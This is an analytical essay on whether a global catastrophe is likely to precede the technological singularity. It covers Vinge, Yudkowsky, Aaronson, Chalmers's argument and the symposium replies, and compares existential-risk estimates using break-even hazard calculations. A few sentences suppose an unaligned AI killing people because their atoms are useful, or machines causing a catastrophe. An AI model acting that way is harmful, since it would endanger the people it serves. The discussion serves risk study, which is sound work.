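Vinge thought that in a world without these technologies, humanity's chances of surviving the century might become more dubious, mainly because of nuclear war. He believed that people in the early 2000s worried about nuclear terrorism and overlooked the "narrow passage" of 1970 to 1990, when the superpowers could have fired tens of thousands of weapons within days, perhaps without any deliberate political decision. He considered a return to mutual assured destruction very plausible, and thought it would probably destroy civilization if environmental stress made it worse. He was sceptical of the claims about nuclear winter, but worried that planning for mutual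 assured destruction keeps raising the damage each side will accept and employs very clever people to make sure of inflicting more.

He sketched three scenarios for the longer term. "A Return to MADness" ends in that war. In "The Golden Age", the population falls peacefully, living standards rise everywhere and the human era lasts for tens of thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", which he found much more plausible than the golden age, civilization repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. According to the summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, the heroes of that world are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools. Vinge conceded that almost nothing is known about such cycles, except that the worst disaster could kill everyone.

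Yudkowsky had considered one round of this cycle in *The Plan to Singularity*. He thought a nuclear war would probably not kill everybody but would set civilization back ten to fifty years, after which the same race between AI and nanotechnology would begin again. He therefore suggested storing AI research where it would survive the war, so that AI would have a better start the second time. Both writers treat nuclear war mostly as a delay.

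Vinge's remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would be unlikely to all die of the same cause. They matter over long periods because even an extinction risk of 0.01 percent a year leaves only about a 14 percent chance of surviving 20,000 years. He wanted the price of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, to fall at least tenfold. He granted that cheap access to space is close to a weapon of mass destruction, so the long-term protection would bring a short-term risk, which he hoped would be small.

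### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 2000 Yudkowsky expected the seed AI to improve itself until it could decide for itself what to do next. He doubted that it mattered whether a mature mind had started as a human baby or as an AI. He therefore thought it was enough for superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology.

By 2008 he no longer believed this. In his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", published that year, he argued that a powerful AI would not be friendly to people by default. It could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. He also warned that designers could not add safe goals to a finished machine at the last moment. They had to work on the goals first, so rushing to build the machine could itself cause the catastrophe.

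His institute's stated purpose changed in the same direction. The 2000 plan had proposed the institute as a way to bring about the singularity. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) later said its aim was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012) added a distinction missing from the earlier plan, between an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, which could destroy everything people value, and a controlled one, which would benefit people enormously.

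Yudkowsky still thought the order of arrival mattered after this change, but he now wanted a method of making AI safe to arrive before anyone could build a powerful AI. In 2000 he had seen general progress in AI as the solution, and now he saw it as shortening the time available to find that method. In the notation above, he had previously treated q as small enough to ignore, but now thought it was very large unless researchers did the necessary work beforehand.

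### Which technologies arrived

Nobody has built a self-replicating assembler. Yudkowsky's original estimate left at most a 5 percent chance that nanotechnology would arrive outside the years 2002 to 2020, and he later moved the date forward. As early as September 2001, *Scientific American* carried articles by Richard Smalley and George Whitesides on why runaway assemblers were unlikely. The reading list *The End of the World* recommends them alongside Joy's essay. In 2008 *Wired*, which had published the essay, reported that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had not reached the level that Joy's scenario required.

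Survival alone would be weak evidence that the danger was small, because nobody would be left to look back on a nanotechnological extinction. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. But the effect does not easily explain how the forecast failed. If the world had merely been lucky, engineers should at least have come close to building assemblers, and they did not.

The forecast of computer hardware was much more accurate. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^17 operations a second in 2018, about three years earlier than the 1996 arithmetic implied. By that arithmetic, computing power should have become infinite three years later. It did not, because matching an estimate of the brain's speed does not make a computer as capable as a human researcher. AI has since advanced a long way without help from nanotechnology.

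If the 2000 plan had succeeded on schedule, it would have produced a self-improving AI by 2010, before anyone knew how to control one, to protect against a weapon that still does not exist. Rushing would have added danger and gained nothing. Yudkowsky could not have known this in 2000, but he did know that his dates were guesses. He still treated the earliest plausible date for nanotechnology as a deadline, without giving similar weight to the chance that an AI built in a hurry would be unsafe.

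Genetic engineering came closest to what these writers feared. Bostrom could already cite Australian researchers who, while trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice, accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. In 2002 a laboratory in New York State assembled working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, and in 2005 American scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. None of these was a doomsday weapon, but laboratories could make dangerous viruses well before superintelligence arrived. Superintelligence can therefore no longer come before engineered disease, though it could still shorten the time during which people have the means of attack without an adequate defence. The value of shortening that time depends on how large the danger is each year.

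## 2008 to 2012: Chalmers's argument and the reply that humanity may die first

In 2000 Yudkowsky had based his deadline on two technologies that he expected within about twenty years. Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, argued that the Singularity would take much longer. Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, had just read Ray Kurzweil's book predicting that people will be able to upload their brains to computers by about 2045. He shared Kurzweil's hopes but was less confident. His blog post gives one reason to expect AI late and another to expect catastrophe soon, and anyone who argues that humanity will die first needs both.

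### Aaronson's long wait

Aaronson said he would guess only at gunpoint, but his guess was that human-level AI would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" unless an unforeseen breakthrough brought it sooner. His main reason came from theoretical computer science, where researchers can often state a problem exactly but have no idea how to solve it. They learn to look for easier questions to answer first, and not to predict how long the original problem will take. He had also written a conversation program at twelve, and got stuck on the part that had to understand what the user asked. When he later studied AI, he found plenty of exciting progress, but he saw no support in the history of science for the idea that a field must either be failing or be on course to reach its ultimate goal within our lifetimes.

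Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Flight, he wrote, looked fifty years off or impossible when it was a hundred years away, and it still looked that way when it was five years away. The objection is fair, but it counts against confident early dates as much as late ones. Aaronson's comparison with unsolved problems leads to the same uncertainty, because not knowing how to solve a problem doesn't show that the solution is far away.

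Aaronson was gloomier than Kurzweil about the danger. He wrote that many ancient civilizations destroyed themselves, but that this time the damage is worldwide and might leave no survivors to start over. He thought humanity was quickly approaching the world's carrying capacity, using up its resources and ruining its oceans and climate.

Aaronson also gave some weight to the Doomsday Argument, which infers from the fact that we are alive now that humanity may be near its end. Suppose civilizations everywhere grow exponentially until they exhaust their planets and die out. If each generation is twice as large as the one before, about half of all the people who ever live are in the last generation, and about seven-eighths are in the last three. Almost everyone in such a universe lives near the end of their civilization, so we shouldn't be surprised if we do too. He had read the rebuttals, and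 treated the argument only as a check on optimism.

The Doomsday Argument can't settle which event comes first, because a singularity might also end the series of ordinary human lives, and the argument applies equally to either ending. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, pointed out that advanced technology might kill everyone or might change people so much that they no longer belong to the group being counted.

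Aaronson allowed that the singularity might come to pass "if humans survive long enough", but he did not compare his two expectations, estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophe, or conclude that one would come first. He had no objection to a few people devoting their lives to studying the singularity, just as he thought a few should worry about asteroids.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers thought academics had neglected the singularity, perhaps because the idea seemed so speculative. He wanted an argument precise enough that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

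1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If they do, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three waits, which might add another century or so. Chalmers chose these readings because they are more cautious than the forecasts of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, who all expected a wait of decades. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he did not much trust dates extrapolated from hardware. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

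Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that people will build AI. The one he came to rely on more is based on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. If the brain is a machine and people learn to emulate it, the emulation will be an AI. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny that any computer could match a human mind. Chalmers answers that his argument doesn't require a computer in the usual sense. If the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build machines that use them too. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect imitation might have no mind. Chalmers replies that he is measuring intelligence by behaviour, and that a mindless system with superintelligent outputs would still transform the world. He concedes that the argument might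 fail if the brain is not mechanical. He thinks the evidence is against that view but cannot rule it out.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a weakness in this reasoning for a symposium on his paper. Intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on one of them, so our existence is poor evidence that it is easy to produce. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses helps to answer this objection, but he moved the evolutionary argument to a secondary role.

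The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people build AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Programs and learning algorithms usually can be improved. Brain emulation is harder to extend, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. The method that best supports his first premise is therefore one of the least suitable for the second. Chalmers still expects emulations to help, either by running faster than people or by teaching researchers enough about the brain to find another method.

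Chalmers uses Good's reasoning for the step from AI+ to AI++. His crucial assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough. They would fit into thirty years if each generation designed the next in about seven months. Chalmers expects machines running on hardware much faster than the brain to be able to work at about that pace.

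The thesis might be false because the increases could shrink. If the first is 10 percent, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the process continues forever but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. According to Chalmers, Drew McDermott raised this kind of objection in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012). Chalmers replied that his argument already assumes a minimum increase at every step. That answers the formal objection but doesn't show that the increases will stay that large. David Thorstad later called the growth assumptions scientifically implausible in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022).

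A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a good test of the thesis. If people could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect this to happen. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains set a limit. A defender of the singularity can answer that machine designers are not restricted to one kind of brain, but the example shows that the thesis needs evidence for each activity someone applies it to.

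Chalmers argued that even if intelligence stops increasing, greater speed alone might have much the same effect. He reasoned that a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels beyond us.

### What counts as a defeater

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". He limits defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems, because otherwise he would be claiming only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. If human beings are not clever enough to design AI+, that makes one of the argument's premises false rather than counting as a defeater.

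Chalmers divides defeaters into motivational ones and situational ones, which are unfavourable circumstances such as a world war, a nanotechnological accident or an energy shortage. He thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+, but says he cannot exclude a disaster that ends technological progress before AI or AI+ arrives. He adds that the machines might cause such a disaster themselves. This could happen after AI but before AI++, so the last few decades of the wait might be more dangerous than the rest.

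Motivational defeaters are decisions not to build more intelligent systems, or to stop others from building them. People might lose interest in building AI, or governments might prevent it by law or by force. AI+ systems might decline to create successors because their designers made them that way, or because they conclude that successors would not be in their interest. Chalmers thought these were the most likely defeaters, although he was far from sure that any would occur. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, most thought the US government would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would build AI+ first.

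People usually frame the timing question as a choice between singularity and catastrophe, but motivational defeaters add a third outcome, in which research stops and nobody dies. Suppose the yearly rates are 1 percent for the singularity, 0.2 percent for a catastrophe and 0.3 percent for a permanent decision to stop. The chance of coming first is then 67 percent for the singularity, 20 percent for the decision to stop and 13 percent for the catastrophe. People who chose to stop would still face any remaining danger of catastrophe. Good's 1965 claim implies that they would eventually die of it, but someone who believes that people can reduce the danger without superintelligence need not agree.

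The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a defeater that would also reduce the danger. Uziel Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the symposium describes Goertzel's "AI Nanny" as a machine of slightly more than human intelligence with powers of surveillance. It would delay the singularity until people understood how to bring it about safely, and protect them from nanotechnology and synthetic biology in the meantime. The delay need not lower the chance of survival. That chance depends on the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years, so a nanny that tripled the wait would leave it unchanged if it also cut the hazard to a third. Chalmers doubted that anyone could build the nanny in time. It is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so he expected a more intelligent AI to exist by the time the nanny was ready, unless one enormous international project outpaced all the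 others.

### Prinz's two routes to doom

Awret edited the symposium, which filled two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers counted 26 contributions, of which about four wholeheartedly endorsed the singularity, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. He placed the philosopher Jesse Prinz among the mild sceptics, even though Prinz's article was titled *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012). Prinz objected that Chalmers's reasoning proves "both too much and too little". It proves too much, Prinz argued, because if it were sound, it would show that the singularity already exists.

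That conclusion comes from the simulation argument, which Bostrom published in 2003. An advanced civilization might run detailed computer simulations of people like its ancestors, and the simulated people would have experiences much like ours. Let f be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that survive long enough to do this, and N the average number of histories that each survivor simulates. For every real history there are fN simulated ones, so the fraction of histories that are simulated is

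fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilization in a hundred survives and each survivor runs a thousand simulations, fN is 10, and about 91 percent of histories are simulated. The fraction is small only if almost no civilization survives or the survivors run hardly any simulations. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom describes the first possibility as almost all civilizations at our stage going extinct before they reach technological maturity.

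Prinz turned this against Chalmers. If a singularity is likely, then superintelligent beings have probably already created many simulated people, and we are probably among them. As Chalmers summarizes the argument, our creators are likely to destroy us before we build AI++ and threaten them, so one of Chalmers's own defeaters is predictable. Prinz himself says we have nothing to worry about. Awret describes the article as a dilemma in which either we are already uploads and the singularity is here, or we are not and it will never come, and we are doomed in both cases.

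Chalmers had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but thought Prinz had overlooked how simulations work. Scientists already run simulations in large batches without watching them, and superintelligent beings might simulate millions of universes overnight and collect the statistics afterwards. People inside an unwatched simulation could not easily influence its makers, who would therefore have little reason to fear them. Most simulated people would then be safe, provided that most simulations are unwatched.

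This answers the claim that our creators would kill us in self-defence, but they might have other reasons to stop the simulation. A simulated world full of superintelligent machines would probably need far more computing power than one full of people, and the creators might not want to pay for it. Nobody inside a simulation can estimate how often its creators would stop one, or at what point.

Even at its strongest, the simulation argument gives no reason to hurry. If our creators end the simulation when AI++ is about to appear, the danger is the same whether that happens in thirty years or three hundred. War and disease, by contrast, threaten people in every year of waiting, so a shorter wait means less danger. The size of the simulation risk depends on how likely we are to be simulated. According to Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom put this at around 20 percent,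 and Chalmers has more recently treated it as a serious possibility. On Bostrom's figure, even if every simulation ended before AI++ appeared, the singularity would still have an 80 percent chance of being possible, before counting any other danger.

Prinz also had a simpler reason for pessimism. According to Chalmers, he suggested that people may destroy themselves through disease, environmental destruction or weapons before they reach a singularity. This argument doesn't depend on simulations, and most of the evidence in the timing debate bears on it. But it is only a claim about what may happen. To show that catastrophe is more likely, a critic needs to estimate the risk in each year and the number of years until a singularity.

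### A slow field and a dangerous world

Two other sceptics in the symposium each supplied part of what Prinz's suggestion needs. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that human-level AI was far off. Chalmers summarises him as saying that designing a machine more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of the human mind. Awret adds that Aleksander expected diminishing returns, with each gain in intelligence adding less and less design ability. If he was right, the wait could be very long.

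McDermott considered the singularity a poor use of attention. According to Chalmers, he thought it more important to talk about environmental catastrophe, followed by nuclear war. This judgment about priorities would make sense even if the singularity were certain to come first. McDermott separately doubted whether AI++ is possible at all.

Chalmers replied to Aleksander that the gap between the AI of 2012 and human-level AI was a reason to doubt that human-level AI would arrive within years, and perhaps within decades, but not much of a reason to doubt his own timescale of centuries. He also rejected the demand for self-knowledge. Engineers might copy a brain by brute force and understand it later by experimenting on the copy, and machine learning might produce intelligence in a way quite unlike the human one.

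He did the same when the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain might be too complex to emulate. Chalmers allowed one century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another for the remaining structure of neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He was a little sceptical of Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that emulation might be possible within decades.

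Chalmers replied to McDermott that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. This is close to Aaronson's view, and the objection that humanity may die first does not defeat it. If the singularity would arrive in exactly a hundred years unless a catastrophe came first, its probability would fall below 1 percent only if the yearly hazard of catastrophe were above 4.6 percent. So someone could believe that humanity will probably destroy itself and still agree that at least a hundred people should think hard about the singularity.

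Prinz suggested that ordinary dangers may end human life. Chalmers replied, "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. This is correct as a defence of the argument, because a catastrophe is by definition a defeater, so no catastrophe, however likely, can make the conclusion false. Chalmers had already written in 2010 that nothing internal to AI could rule out defeaters, and that people would have to argue on other grounds about how likely they were.

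However, someone needs those other grounds to know which event will come first, so Chalmers's reply does not help answer the timing question. Similarly, a doctor may be right that a treatment will work in ten years, if the patient lives that long, but this tells the patient very little about the chance of recovery.

### The break-even hazard

Chalmers's own dates allow a rough answer to what he left open. If the machines will arrive in T years unless a catastrophe stops the work, the survival formula e^(−cT) gives humanity's chance of getting there. The chance is exactly one half when the yearly hazard c is

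c = ln 2 / T,

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. For the three centuries that Chalmers allowed for brain emulation, this comes to about 0.23 percent a year. Above that level, a catastrophe is the more likely of the two events to come first. If the wait is only thirty years, the break-even hazard is ten times as high.

| Length of the wait | Break-even hazard per year | As odds |
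|---|---|---|
| 30 years (Chalmers would be surprised by AI this soon) | 2.3% | 1 in 43 |
| 90 years (from 2010 to 2100) | 0.77% | 1 in 130 |
| 300 years (Chalmers's allowance for emulation) | 0.23% | 1 in 433 |
| 1,000 years (within Aaronson's guess) | 0.07% | 1 in 1,443 |

These waits cover only the time to human-level AI. If the steps to AI+ and AI++ take another thirty years each, the wait of 300 years becomes 360 and the break-even hazard falls from 0.23 to 0.19 percent. Aaronson's guess makes the sceptic's case much easier to make. Over a wait of a thousand years, a danger too small for most people to notice in their lifetimes would be enough to make extinction more likely than the singularity.

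The figure of 0.23 percent is a little unfair to Chalmers, because he offered three centuries as a cautious allowance and thought AI more likely than not before 2100. Suppose instead that the wait is equally likely to be 90 or 300 years. The break-even hazard is then about 0.4 percent. At a hazard of 0.23 percent, humanity's chance of reaching AI is 66 percent rather than 50.

Chalmers made his premises safer by allowing centuries instead of decades, but people who really had to wait for centuries would face much more danger. His caution does not make the singularity less likely, because allowing more time in a forecast does not slow research. Suppose that research has a 1 percent chance a year of producing the singularity if nothing interferes, and that c is 0.2 percent. A forecast of "within 30 years" then has a 26 percent chance of being correct if no catastrophe is possible, and 25 percent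 once the danger is included. For "within 300 years" the figures are 95 and 81 percent. The longer forecast is more likely to be correct either way, but a reader who ignores the qualification "absent defeaters" will overestimate its chance by fourteen percentage points, compared with one point for the short forecast.

The longer timescale has an advantage when civilization can recover from the catastrophe, as Yudkowsky thought it probably would after a nuclear war. If AI would otherwise arrive in 25 years, a fifty-year delay falsifies a forecast of thirty years. The same delay would move an arrival 90 years away to 140, which is still well "within centuries". Over three centuries, the dangers that matter most are those from which civilization never recovers or takes several hundred years to recover. A critic who relies on the break-even figure of 0.23 percent therefore can't count every nuclear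 war towards it.

Robin Hanson, an economist in the symposium, raised a different difficulty with long waits. He thought Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because human intelligence is growing anyway. Average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture and the economy develop as well. Hanson argued that, given enough time, these trends would lead to superintelligence without any explosion. Chalmers replied that three points a decade is only 90 points in three hundred years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nothing like AI++. His answer works for three centuries, but it weakens over longer waits. If AI takes millennia, as Aaronson thought possible, slow growth might produce superintelligence first.

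The break-even figures also affect the disagreement with McDermott about what people should work on. Suppose the hazard is 0.23 percent a year and that efforts to prevent war and environmental collapse cut it in half. Those efforts raise humanity's chance of reaching the singularity from 93 to 97 percent if it is thirty years away, and from 50 to 71 percent if it is three hundred years away. So someone who wants the singularity to happen and accepts Chalmers's slowest estimate has a much stronger reason to follow McDermott's advice than someone who expects it within a generation.

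## 2008 to 2026: how likely the other catastrophes are

If human-level AI is three centuries away, a catastrophe is more likely than not to come first only if its annual probability is above about 0.23 percent. Prinz and Chalmers left open whether the risk is that high. Other researchers had begun to estimate it a few years earlier, and most of their estimates are below that level when AI is excluded. But they had little evidence, and some of their estimates for the same threat differ by a factor of thousands.

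### An informal survey in Oxford

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford guessed how likely various disasters were before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers. The median for human extinction from any cause was 19 percent. Superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology tied as the most likely causes, at 5 percent each. The medians for the other causes included 4 percent for all wars together, 2 percent for an engineered pandemic and 1 percent for nuclear war.

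In his database of such estimates, the researcher Michael Aird (2020) converts the 19 percent into a hazard of 0.23 percent a year, which happens to equal the break-even level for three centuries. But the 19 percent includes superintelligent AI, and a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence cannot stop people from building one. If the causes are independent, dividing the 81 percent chance of surviving everything by the 95 percent chance of surviving AI gives an 85 percent chance of surviving everything else, or a hazard of about 0.17 percent a year. Also excluding nanotechnology lowers the hazard to 0.11 percent.

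Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers. Some of these may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also suspected "unpacking bias", the tendency to judge a danger more likely after thinking about its separate causes.

Forecasters later became much less worried about nanotechnology. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) collected forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus about what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. In July 2023, nanotechnology got 3 percent, compared with 41 percent for AI, 33 percent for nuclear war, 27 percent for biotechnology and 5 percent for climate change. These figures can add up to 109 percent because Metaculus asked about each cause separately, with a different number of forecasters for each question. Adding up estimates for separate threats may overstate the total in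 the same way.

### What survival can prove

Natural disasters are the only threats with a long record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used that record to find their upper limit on μ, the yearly rate of natural extinction. The chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−200,000μ). At a rate of one in 14,000 a year, that chance is about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, which makes that rate unlikely but possible. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the limit of one in 87,000 drops to one in 870,000.

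Even if the chance of a natural catastrophe were one in 14,000 a year, the singularity would still be more likely to come first unless it were nearly 10,000 years away. Natural catastrophes can therefore be ignored in most versions of the timing argument.

A long record of survival might be misleading, because only survivors can examine it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with several models of how long it takes a species to develop science. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million. The few species that developed science before dying out would nearly all do so early, and would look back on a record of about 1,000 years. Humans look back on 200,000, so the extinction rate is probably not that high. This argument fails if science always takes the same long time, because every species that studies its past would then have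 a long record, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this implausible, partly because some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

They stressed that their limit doesn't cover nuclear weapons or other dangers that earlier humans never faced. The same calculation, applied to the 81 years since Hiroshima, gives only weak evidence that the risk is low. If nuclear war had a 2.8 percent chance of ending the species each year, humanity would still have had a one in ten chance of lasting this long. That rate is above the break-even hazard for a wait of only thirty years.

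Near misses are better evidence, since people survive to record them. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) writes that one person's choice stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange on at least two occasions, Vasili Arkhipov's and later Stanislav Petrov's. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that if only one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, Kennedy's odds would make the extinction risk for 1962 more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and near misses provide no evidence about it.

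### Ord's estimates and the break-even hazard

Toby Ord, who also co-wrote the survival study, published the most widely used estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Like Bostrom, he counted permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The table compares his figures, as Aird lists them, with the Oxford medians.

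| Threat | Oxford survey: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | not asked | 3.3% |
| Other human-made dangers, including nanotechnology | 5.5% (nanotechnology only) | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | not asked | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | not asked | 0.1% |
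| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 19% | 17% |

Subtracting Ord's one in ten for AI from his total of one in six leaves one in fifteen, or 6.7 percent a century. The constant yearly hazard that produces this is

c = −ln(1 − 1/15) / 100,

or about 0.07 percent. Adding up his other threats one by one gives about 9 percent a century instead, or 0.09 percent a year. The difference comes partly from rounding and partly from the fact that separate probabilities don't simply add up.

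At a risk of 0.07 percent a year, the chance that a catastrophe comes before AI is about 2 percent if AI is thirty years away, 6 percent if it is ninety years away and 19 percent if it is three hundred years away. It reaches 50 percent only after about a thousand years. On these figures Prinz's fear is reasonable as a warning, but a catastrophe is more likely to come first only if AI takes about as long as Aaronson expected.

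Ord wrote that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If all the threats other than AI are three times as likely as he estimated, their combined risk is 20 percent a century, or 0.22 percent a year, almost exactly the break-even level for three centuries. Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* called a factor of 3 surprisingly narrow and suggested that the true figures might differ by a factor of ten or more.

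About three-fifths of Ord's non-AI risk comes from "unforeseen" and "other" human-made dangers. He gave each category at least twenty times the risk of nuclear war. New technologies will probably bring new dangers, but nobody can check a risk estimate for dangers that haven't been identified. The "other" category also includes dystopias, and a dystopian government might continue AI research, so some of that risk shouldn't count towards c.

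It is also unclear what the subtraction removes. Aird pointed out that "unaligned AI" might mean only machines that seize power, or might also include people misusing obedient machines, or AI making nuclear deterrence less stable. The last two could happen before superintelligence and prevent it. If Ord counted them under AI, subtracting the whole one in ten understates the danger of the wait.

Some writers gave much higher totals. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilization no better than an even chance of surviving the century, which Aird converts to 0.71 percent a year. In 2009 Willard Wells put the yearly risk of extinction at 0.3 to 0.4 percent. If either was right, and if AI was not most of the danger, a catastrophe would probably come first if the singularity took one to two centuries to arrive. The philosopher William MacAskill, by contrast, put existential risk this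 century at 1 percent, or about 0.01 percent a year. Aird warned that many of these people had read each other's estimates, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

Two of the estimates in the database are especially far apart. James Fodor, replying to Ord, put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 percent over a century. Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from them is more than 15,000 times as high. Fodor said his numbers "should not be taken very seriously" and were meant mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord.

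### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow such disagreements in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts, 32 of them in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Over four months, they went through four stages of forecasting and debate. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants could not be rewarded after an extinction they had correctly predicted, so on long-range questions the institute rewarded them for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

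The organisers hoped the two groups would come to agree, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they did not. Mandel reports that nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55 percent, while the superforecasters put it at 0.074 percent. For extinction from AI, the AI experts' median was 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. In both groups, the estimated risk from AI was therefore about five times the estimated risk from nuclear weapons.

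The disagreement about nuclear weapons matters little for the timing question. Even the experts' figure is only about 0.007 percent a year. At that rate, nuclear extinction would be more likely than not to come before the singularity only if the singularity were nearly 10,000 years away. The superforecasters gave a 0.8 percent chance that an engineered disease would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. That is about 0.01 percent a year, and most of those plagues would leave many people alive.

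Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and found the groups equally accurate overall. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts, and neither group has a track record on forecasting extinction.

Smaller catastrophes are easier to study. In a 2024 survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. That is about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year, respectively.

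The experts' figure is just above the break-even level for three centuries, but it includes wars that most of humanity would survive. If the yearly rates stay constant, the experts' forecasts, combined with the tournament's extinction figures, imply that about one in 35 of the wars counted would end in extinction. The superforecasters' forecasts imply about one in 50. These ratios are approximate because the panels were different, but they suggest that the two groups disagree much more about whether a nuclear war will happen than about how likely it would be to kill everyone.

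Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how far experts and skilled forecasters differ on nuclear use and its consequences. It illustrates why these judgments matter in a crisis with the example of 1962, when the hawks among Kennedy's advisers preferred whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves tried above all to keep that risk low. The hazard of nuclear war therefore depends partly on how much risk leaders will accept, which can change with each government.

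### How the dangers have changed since 2020

About four years later, Ord updated his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited* and concluded that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard projections, partly because people had acted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range reflected only better knowledge, since the climate had never been as sensitive as the worst estimates allowed.

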